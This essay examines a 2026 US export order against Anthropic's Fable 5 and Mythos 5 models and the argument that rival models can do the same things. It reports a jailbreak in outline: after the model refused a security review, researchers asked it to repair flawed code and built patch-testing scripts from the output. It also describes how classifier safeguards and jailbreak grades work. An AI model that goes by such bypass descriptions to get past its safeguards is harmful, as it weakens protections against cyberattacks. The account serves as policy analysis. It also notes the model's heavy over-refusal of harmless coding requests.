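# Similar abilities in rival AI models as an argument against restricting one developer

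## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the test behind it

When a government restricts one company's AI model, the company can answer that competing models do the same things. This parity argument supports two complaints. The first is that the rule is unfair because it burdens one firm for an ability its rivals also sell. The second is that the restriction protects nobody because anyone who wants the ability can get it from a rival. Those who reject the argument hold that a government should judge a threat by what a model can do and how well its maker guards that ability, regardless of who else has it.

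On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that the San Francisco AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get its help finding software flaws. Anthropic replied that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. By 1 July both models were available again, though Mythos 5 was limited to a set of approved US organisations.

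### One model, two products

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code, or a method, that uses one. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes further work, and serious attacks often chain several exploits together. Defenders also look for vulnerabilities, to repair ("patch") them before attackers can use them. Attackers and defenders therefore make much the same request when they ask an AI model to check code for flaws.

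In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in open-source code that human researchers had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks on its own. The company considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 launch partners, all US technology or financial firms, and then to about 40 more US software companies, so that they could patch their own systems first. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon was one of the launch partners.

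The successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched on 9 June. Anthropic's launch post said that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same arrangement. Because the two products differ only in their safeguards, someone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards might gain access to Mythos 5's capabilities. That is why a bypass could alarm people even though it produced quite ordinary results.

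The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier is triggered, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, replies instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. In the company's own tests of offensive cyber tasks, with the switch to Opus 4.8 turned off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them.

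A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder grade, the minor jailbreak, which depends on how the company sets its classifiers. The classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still gets only harmless help. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier Anthropic launch, and users complained about it. A minor jailbreak gets into the margin or a little beyond it but reaches none of the core harmful behaviours.

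Before release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for the flaws they find) without producing a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said in advance that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days. The company had therefore never promised that Fable 5 would resist every bypass, and the June dispute was over how much this one mattered.

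### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and sells access to its models through its cloud business. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, the finding then reached the White House almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to officials there on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else. They urged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the jailbreak and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the frontier models, including those from other labs.

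Other accounts differ. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes the Financial Times as placing Jassy's conversation on the Friday and describing it as a warning about frontier models in general, not Anthropic in particular. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called on Thursday night to share a report of access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice and that it keeps such talks private. When a member of Congress later asked about Jassy's role, Under Secretary Kessler, whose Commerce bureau runs export controls, would neither confirm nor deny it, S&P Global reported. The discrepancy matters because, if Jassy was worried about every frontier model,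 a general concern became an order against one firm at some point between his call and the letter.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House had the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, audit Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that users could strip the guardrails away. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said more vaguely that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. As reported, the NSA's conclusion covered Fable 5's guardrails, not whether a rival's model would have produced the same results. The agency was not neutral either. Herrera and Nolan cite the Washington Post for the claim that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

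Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. The administration says officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the official account in a post the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarised. According to Sacks, a partner whom both sides trusted had come forward with a jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or take the model down, and the government acted "reluctantly" only after Amodei declined. Sacks considers a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. A source who knew the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem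 or pause access.

A source at Anthropic described a much shorter conversation to Axios, saying the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further explanation. A source close to the company said it had told officials about the planned release several times and none had objected. In the calls that followed, Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple, that it exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could achieve the same thing. Herrera and Nolan report that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. So the government had heard and rejected the parity argument before it issued any order.

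The accounts agree that the government asked Anthropic to take the model down and that Anthropic left it up. They differ on how long the company had and how much evidence it saw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that the letter contained no details of the security concern.

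That letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify a specific company that it needs an export licence (whether the law supports this use is disputed). Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's copy of the letter, as quoted by thezvi. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

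The government wanted a general shutdown. According to Wall Street Journal reporting reproduced by thezvi, Amodei told Lutnick that evening that the order meant Anthropic could not have the model out, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." A US official later gave Axios much the same account.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that nobody had raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. The company was also already at odds with the administration and was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over the military use of its models. Sacks denied that those disputes had anything to do with the order.

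### The way back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first round of talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes.

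On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, on terms described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. His department had considered the risk of diversion, meaning controlled technology reaching a user or a use it was not meant for, and he was satisfied with the safeguards. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under control, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 came back first even though it was the less guarded product, presumably because limiting it to a short list of known customers reduced the risk of misuse, which classifiers have to do for a product open to anyone.

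The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for the other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

### What Amazon's researchers did

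The underlying evidence is thin for an episode of this size, and few people have seen it. The fullest description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who founded Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

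By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with vulnerabilities already listed in the security industry's public catalogue, along with new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. They asked for a security review, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code, a request programmers make every day, and Fable 5 did. With several further manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that test whether the patches hold.

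Moussouris concluded that there had been no real bypass. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (reprinted in Willison, 2026). Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and in her view a model that could not help with that work would be useless to them.

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the method led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Moussouris mentions test scripts but no exploit. The two may well be describing the same output, since one way to check a patch is to try the flaw it is supposed to close, but neither account confirms this. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic described only a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It did not mention the exploit demonstration or the flaws that Amazon's researchers had planted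 themselves. These differences don't make Anthropic's main point wrong, but its first public description of the evidence was milder than its second.

The design of the test limits the conclusions it can support. The researchers already knew where the flaws were, because the flaws had been catalogued or the researchers had planted them. Mythos was frightening because it could find unknown flaws in code that experts had already searched, and build attacks from them. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that Amazon tried to do this through the bypass. Moussouris also gives no scores for the three models, so her account doesn't establish whether Fable 5 did the repairs any better than Opus.

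Her reading carries some weight because she knows the subject and sits on a technical advisory committee of the department that issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the document, and she has long campaigned against export controls that restrict defensive security work. She helped renegotiate an international agreement on that issue.

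Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who is now at the AI security company Corridor, told reporters in late June that Amazon's research showed no risk that was absent from other public models, including Chinese ones. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he had reviewed an analysis of the research, which put him a step further from the evidence than Moussouris. He also wrote an open letter in which security professionals asked Commerce to lift the controls. Moussouris, who signed it too, says the other signatories had not yet read the paper at that point. Their letter is therefore poor evidence of what the report contained, though it is good evidence of what the profession thought of the order.

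Amazon has said little about the test in public. On the eve of Fable 5's return, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud division, published a post on the episode titled *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She wrote that the most important job of the guardrails was to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research, and that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to strengthen them. She praised the result but did not describe the original finding or say whether other companies' models would have behaved the same way.

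### Anthropic's re-tests and the new classifier

Anthropic's factual case for parity rests on a comparison it ran itself. On the night of the order, the company said it had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the directive, and that the level of ability shown there was widely available, including from GPT-5.5, the only rival it named. It also said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

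In its post of 30 June, Anthropic wrote that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. It named three: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot. It also listed eight models that could produce the same single exploit demonstration as Fable 5. These were those three plus Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

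Haiku 4.5 is the most informative entry because it belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models. If it can reproduce the demonstration, the demonstration was easy. That supports the company's claim that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also makes the exercise useless for ranking models, since a task that every model can do doesn't show which is best.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the post gives no prompts, number of attempts or success rates. It also does not specify whether the models had to search for the flaws or were told roughly where to look. A model would count as capable whether it succeeded every time or once in fifty tries. Still, the claim is modest, and two other people support it. Stamos based his view on the analysis he saw, and Moussouris wrote that the other US models had almost all of Fable 5's abilities, or soon would,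 and had fewer guardrails. There appears to be no published government test that contradicts the claim. Anthropic is very probably right that rivals could produce these particular results.

Anthropic still changed the safeguards. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that this blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases the model may still give some information, but Anthropic judges it too little to help an attacker. Fable 5 now also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the first point, at least for this technique, but partly right about the second, as Anthropic acknowledges.

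According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is slightly at odds with the official's recollection that CAISI had sent back Anthropic's earlier changes, although a safeguard can be strong by industry standards and still fall short of what a government wants.

Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's re-test. For flaws as simple as those in the report, a blocked user may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. The classifier withholds only the help that Fable 5 could give and Opus 4.8 could not, and nobody has published a measurement of that difference.

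### Three kinds of parity

"Other models can do this too" had at least three meanings in June 2026, and the evidence for each is different.

Output parity means that rival models can produce the results that caused the alarm. Anthropic claimed this based on re-tests in which GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduced the exploit demonstration, so a user could get those results without Fable 5.

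Underlying parity means that rival models are equally capable once all safeguards are off. Anthropic claimed the opposite here. In the same post that lists eight models able to match the demonstration, it said that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". The administration agreed. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the same process. The two sides could therefore read the same report and agree on how the models ranked but still disagree about the order, because Anthropic was talking about the results in the report and the official was talking about the model behind them.

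Deployed parity means that ordinary users get equally capable help from rival models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic came close to claiming this on 12 June, when it said that its layers of defence made the risks of Fable 5 "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Fable 5 refused Amazon's first request, a plain security review, while Anthropic said other public models would find the flaws without any bypass. For that request, rival models were if anything more useful to the public. Deployed parity lasts only as long as the safeguards do. Someone with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would have something close to Mythos 5, and by Anthropic's own ranking no rival sold a comparable model.

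## The fairness argument: similar models should face similar rules

Anthropic accepted that a government may restrict AI models. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". Its fairness complaint rests on three premises:

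1. A government should treat like cases alike, and needs a reason for any difference.
2. Rival models were like Fable 5 in the respect that led officials to act.
3. Officials restricted Fable 5 and left the rivals on sale.

If all three hold, the government wronged Anthropic, even if a rule covering every such model would have been sensible. The argument doesn't show whether Fable 5 was dangerous. It also doesn't determine the remedy, because officials could end the unfairness by lifting the restriction on Fable 5 or by restricting similar models too.

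Few people would reject the principle that like cases should be treated alike, and in mid-June only Anthropic's models were under an export order. The argument therefore depends on whether rival models were similar in the ways relevant to the government's reason for acting.

### What the models had to have in common

If the government issued the order because of the results in Amazon's report, the fairness argument is strong, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could very probably produce the same results. But so could Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which the order also left on sale. An order aimed at those results would have had to cover all of these models, so either the government made a very large oversight or it was worried about something else.

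The official who spoke to Axios pointed instead to the bar that Mythos had set. On that account, the question was whether rivals' underlying abilities matched those of Mythos, and Anthropic itself denied that they did. A company can't easily call its model the best in the world at exploiting software and also say that its rivals' models are the same in the respect that matters.

The fairness argument is stronger when it compares the models as sold. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards meant that the deployed model provided no unique offensive abilities. If the public could get no more help with an attack from Fable 5 than from GPT-5.5, Anthropic can say that officials punished it for an ability it had blocked. Officials could answer that someone had just bypassed those safeguards. Anthropic's response was that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. The dispute depends on how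 much further a skilled user could have taken the same technique, and no published test settles that.

### A standard that would stop every release

Anthropic also argued that the government could not consistently apply its standard, which Anthropic described as recalling a commercial model because someone had found a narrow jailbreak. It wrote that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a stronger charge than unequal treatment, because if applying a rule consistently would shut down an industry, officials who apply it once must be choosing their target on some other ground.

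The claim about safeguards is sound, as far as anyone knows. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which introduced the company's next flagship model two weeks after the order, describes more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI still kept a process for responding quickly to any found later.

Anthropic's description of the standard is more doubtful. Sacks's version required a company to fix a known bypass or take the model down until it had. Anthropic met that standard in under three weeks. Applying it to every lab would cause repeated, expensive interruptions but wouldn't stop releases. If it covered only models at Mythos's level, it would have affected few others in June. Anthropic was probably right about the rule it described, but the government wasn't using that rule.

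The company had to guess, though, because the letter gave no details. Anthropic later pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the proposed scores measures how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than widely available tools, including weaker AI models. A government that adopted the scale would write a version of the parity argument into its rules.

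### OpenAI's cyber model went ahead

On 22 June, while both Anthropic models were still under the order, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with looser restrictions for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that the updated model had slightly outscored Mythos 5 on one benchmark, and that it was unclear why OpenAI could proceed while Anthropic could not. Neither the White House nor OpenAI answered Axios' questions.

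According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the company offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders, with monitoring and review, and had worked with CAISI on testing before deployment. The model is closer to Mythos 5, which was also a permissive model for vetted security users, than to Fable 5, which anyone could buy. Yet OpenAI was announcing cyber-access partnerships with Australia, Japan, several European countries and others, while Anthropic could not let its own foreign engineers use Mythos 5.

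The jailbreak doesn't explain this difference, since Anthropic had already lifted Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards for its users. Officials may have doubted that Anthropic could keep a restricted model restricted, which would be a relevant difference between the companies whatever their models could do. Tom's Hardware reports that in April outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model, and the reported suspicion about a China-linked group was another reason for doubt. Lutnick's later letter, which discussed diversion, fits this explanation. But Anthropic says nobody raised Chinese access in the jailbreak talks, and officials may have named Mythos 5 only because it was the same underlying model as Fable 5. Of the comparisons available in June, this one gives the fairness complaint the most force.

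Defenders of the order can reply that a regulator has to start with the first case it learns of, because an agency that examined every rival before acting would often act too late. Officials had a report about Fable 5, and there is no sign that they had a similar one about GPT-5.5-Cyber.

That excuse weakens as the agency learns more. Jassy had reportedly said he was worried about every lab's models, and Anthropic had told officials about rivals' abilities before the letter arrived. By 22 June, officials had had ten days to investigate. Perhaps CAISI's earlier testing had satisfied them about OpenAI, although Anthropic says it too had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The difference in treatment later narrowed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber,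 in August. Commerce had already lifted the controls on Mythos 5 by then.

### Earlier disputes as evidence of motive

Some critics saw the unequal treatment as a sign of the government's real motives. In February the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept the military and some military contractors from using its models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, traces the designation to the company's ethical and safety concerns about AI in war, and adds that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's models. According to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*, Judge Rita Lin found in March that the statute did not support "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the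 government.

To critics, a directive that restricted Anthropic but not a similar rival looked like a continuation of that pattern. Axios mentioned reports that personality clashes had helped prompt the directive.

Sacks's denial that the earlier disputes played any part is secondhand evidence from an ally of the president. He begins his post, as reproduced by Tom's Hardware, by saying that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was writing what he believed to be true. But he also wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that is roughly what happened. Officials who wanted to punish Anthropic could have prolonged the matter for much longer.

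Officials may have had a real security concern and still been less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with a company they liked. The public evidence can't rule out this milder version of the suspicion.

Unequal treatment suggests a hidden motive only to the extent that the models were alike, so this argument depends on the same disputed premise. It is weak for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, since officials had a reason to distinguish them, and stronger for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. An official who dislikes a company may also be right about its model. Proof of spite would discredit the decision-maker, but someone would still have to find out whether the bypass was dangerous. (The courts have their own tests for unequal treatment and improper motive, which a later section covers.)

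### Does candour get punished?

Anthropic had spent the spring telling people how dangerous its model was, and some of Trump's allies blamed the company for the scrutiny that followed. On a podcast quoted by O'Brien, Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in the warning. In his June post, he argued that Anthropic's refusal to act on a bypass was inconsistent because the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

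An order against only the company that publicises a danger worries people who want AI companies to disclose what their models can do. If rivals that stay quiet can keep selling similar models, they have a reason to disclose less. Even if Anthropic deserved the order, the government would then lose its earliest source of warning, because developers see their models before anyone else does.

A company that calls its model exceptional invites exceptional treatment, so officials who believed Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5 had a reason to treat it differently. That answers the charge of unfairness quite well, but rivals can still learn from a fair penalty to keep quiet about what their own models can do.

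OpenAI, at least, spoke up in August, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had adequate safeguards, and quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had volunteered its plans. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. One company's disclosure is limited evidence, particularly as OpenAI's own safety policy required the slowdown. Outsiders would also have trouble noticing if another firm kept quiet.

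### Restricting everyone: the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Winning the fairness argument would not necessarily have brought Anthropic's models back online, because the government could have made the rules equal by restricting rivals too. Something close to that happened two weeks after the order.

On 25 June, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that models of that calibre were now handled this way. The next day, OpenAI opened the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, to roughly 20 approved customers. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the general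 release on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI.

This is good evidence against the idea that officials cared only about Anthropic. Sol was, if anything, the less capable model. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) puts it slightly behind Mythos 5, and OpenAI said it didn't reach the company's own Critical threshold. The request also doesn't look like a hurried attempt to seem impartial, since Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

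The two companies were still treated differently. Anthropic received a legal order that took a product away from existing customers for nearly three weeks. OpenAI received a request that delayed a new product by 13 days, and the reports mention no bar on its foreign staff.

Sources disagree about how free OpenAI was to refuse. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites sources who say Lutnick called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against releasing the model without approval. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", pointing to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which bars mandatory licensing of AI releases. If the official was right, only Anthropic was ever compelled, but if Lutnick gave that warning, the two firms faced more similar pressure than the paperwork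 suggests.

Cooperation may explain much of the difference. Officials asked both companies to hold back a model. OpenAI agreed, while objecting to the practice as a long-term default. Anthropic refused, and officials then ordered it to comply. Asking first and compelling only those who refuse is a defensible way to regulate. But officials asked OpenAI to postpone a launch, whereas they asked Anthropic for much more, to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic considered the evidence for doing so trivial.

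Sol shows officials applying a Mythos-level bar to a second company, but it doesn't answer the complaint that GPT-5.5 could stay on sale when it could find the same flaws. Only the view that those flaws were never the real concern explains why it could.

Several critics thought that restricting two companies without a published rule was no better than restricting one. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, O'Brien reported. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. Other critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan warned that without published criteria or an appeal, officials could favour one firm over another. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that the country would depart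 from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The same article noted that US labs could now face a speed limit that Chinese rivals would not, so treating American firms alike had created a new inequality with foreign ones.

### After July

Fortune (2026) reported that early in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Under the fairness argument, developers should share a common process like this one. But the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold deciding which models it covers is classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10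 September. Outsiders therefore can't check whether two similar models fall on the same side of the threshold.

The known cases since then are mixed. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them. That request appeared even-handed. Later that month, OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 amid security worries, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026), though it is unclear whether officials had any part in the decision.

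A breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is harder to reconcile with equal treatment. Fortune (2026) reported that it involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. An actual intrusion into another company is more serious than a test that turned up known flaws. Yet the only reported response was OpenAI's own, which was to deactivate the unreleased model and tighten security around its testing. No government order like the June one appears in these reports. Officials could point out that OpenAI was cooperating and that the failure was in how it ran its tests, not in a product's safeguards. But if those differences justify different treatment, a company's conduct counts at least as much as its model's abilities, and showing that two models are equally capable won't be enough to show that their makers deserve the same treatment.

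Independent testing could help settle such comparisons. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they do, the people who test whether rival models are alike will report to a White House that critics accuse of favouring some developers.

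## The effectiveness argument: a restriction does little if substitutes exist

A fair restriction can still be useless. If the Commerce Department had restricted every American model that could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, Anthropic could not have complained of unequal treatment, but an attacker who wanted those results could still have used Kimi K2.7. Conversely, an official who singles out a company out of spite may still protect the public well if nothing else can do what that company's model does.

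The effectiveness argument is that attackers who lose the restricted model will switch to another and do about as much damage. Critics of the June order usually added that defenders would lose more than attackers. The two claims need different evidence, and they conflict more than the critics admitted.

### The open letter of 14 June

Two days after the order, Alex Stamos and other security professionals published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former security chiefs. Signatories came from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, according to *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026).

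The signatories accepted that AI had made it much easier to find flaws and write exploits, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at both. But they wrote that these models were "not uniquely good", and that many signatories used other models for security audits every day. Some of those were open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The signatories put Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American models. They also thought the Chinese government probably had private models better than any published one.

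This comes close to a claim of underlying parity, which Anthropic rejects, since it ranks Mythos 5 above every rival. If the signatories were right, even a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it would have been serious if Anthropic was right. In that case, the argument from substitutes applies only to the modest results that Amazon obtained.

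Anthropic is more believable than the signatories on this point. It was under an export order, so it had good reason to play down its model, but it didn't. The signatories' letter contains no test results. They had experience with the other models, but most of them had probably never used Mythos 5, which had been available for three days and only to Glasswing partners.

In her Luta Security post, Moussouris wrote that many foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls cannot reach, would match Fable and Mythos within months. In her view, the restriction harmed defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers". Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

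That is often true of bans on software, because criminals keep using copies that companies have deleted. It was less true in June, because Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. Once Anthropic switched it off, nobody could keep using it in defiance of the order. Attackers could only move to another model, and defenders could do the same. Capdevielle's point therefore also depends on attackers having a wider choice of substitutes. That is plausible, since a bank may have rules against sending its code to a Chinese model and a criminal gang has no such rules.

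### Marginal risk

The effectiveness argument rests on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The idea became prominent in an earlier dispute over whether companies should publish their models' weights. Opponents warned that criminals could remove the safeguards and get help with weapons, scams or cyberattacks, and that developers could not recall the weights once thousands of people had copied them. Supporters replied that people could already find much of this help by searching the web.

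*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, credits an earlier policy brief with urging people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
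2. Establish how much of that harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Work out how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied it to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis could still be correct, but could not by itself show an increased risk.

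One case the researchers examined was automated vulnerability detection, the ability at issue in June 2026. Attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd input until something breaks, and defenders could run the same tools first. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this detection with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low.

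That verdict dates from February 2024 and rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep their better access to the best detection tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview put the third assumption in doubt, and the June order took the best tool away from defenders. The procedure still works, but we can't assume the low estimate still holds.

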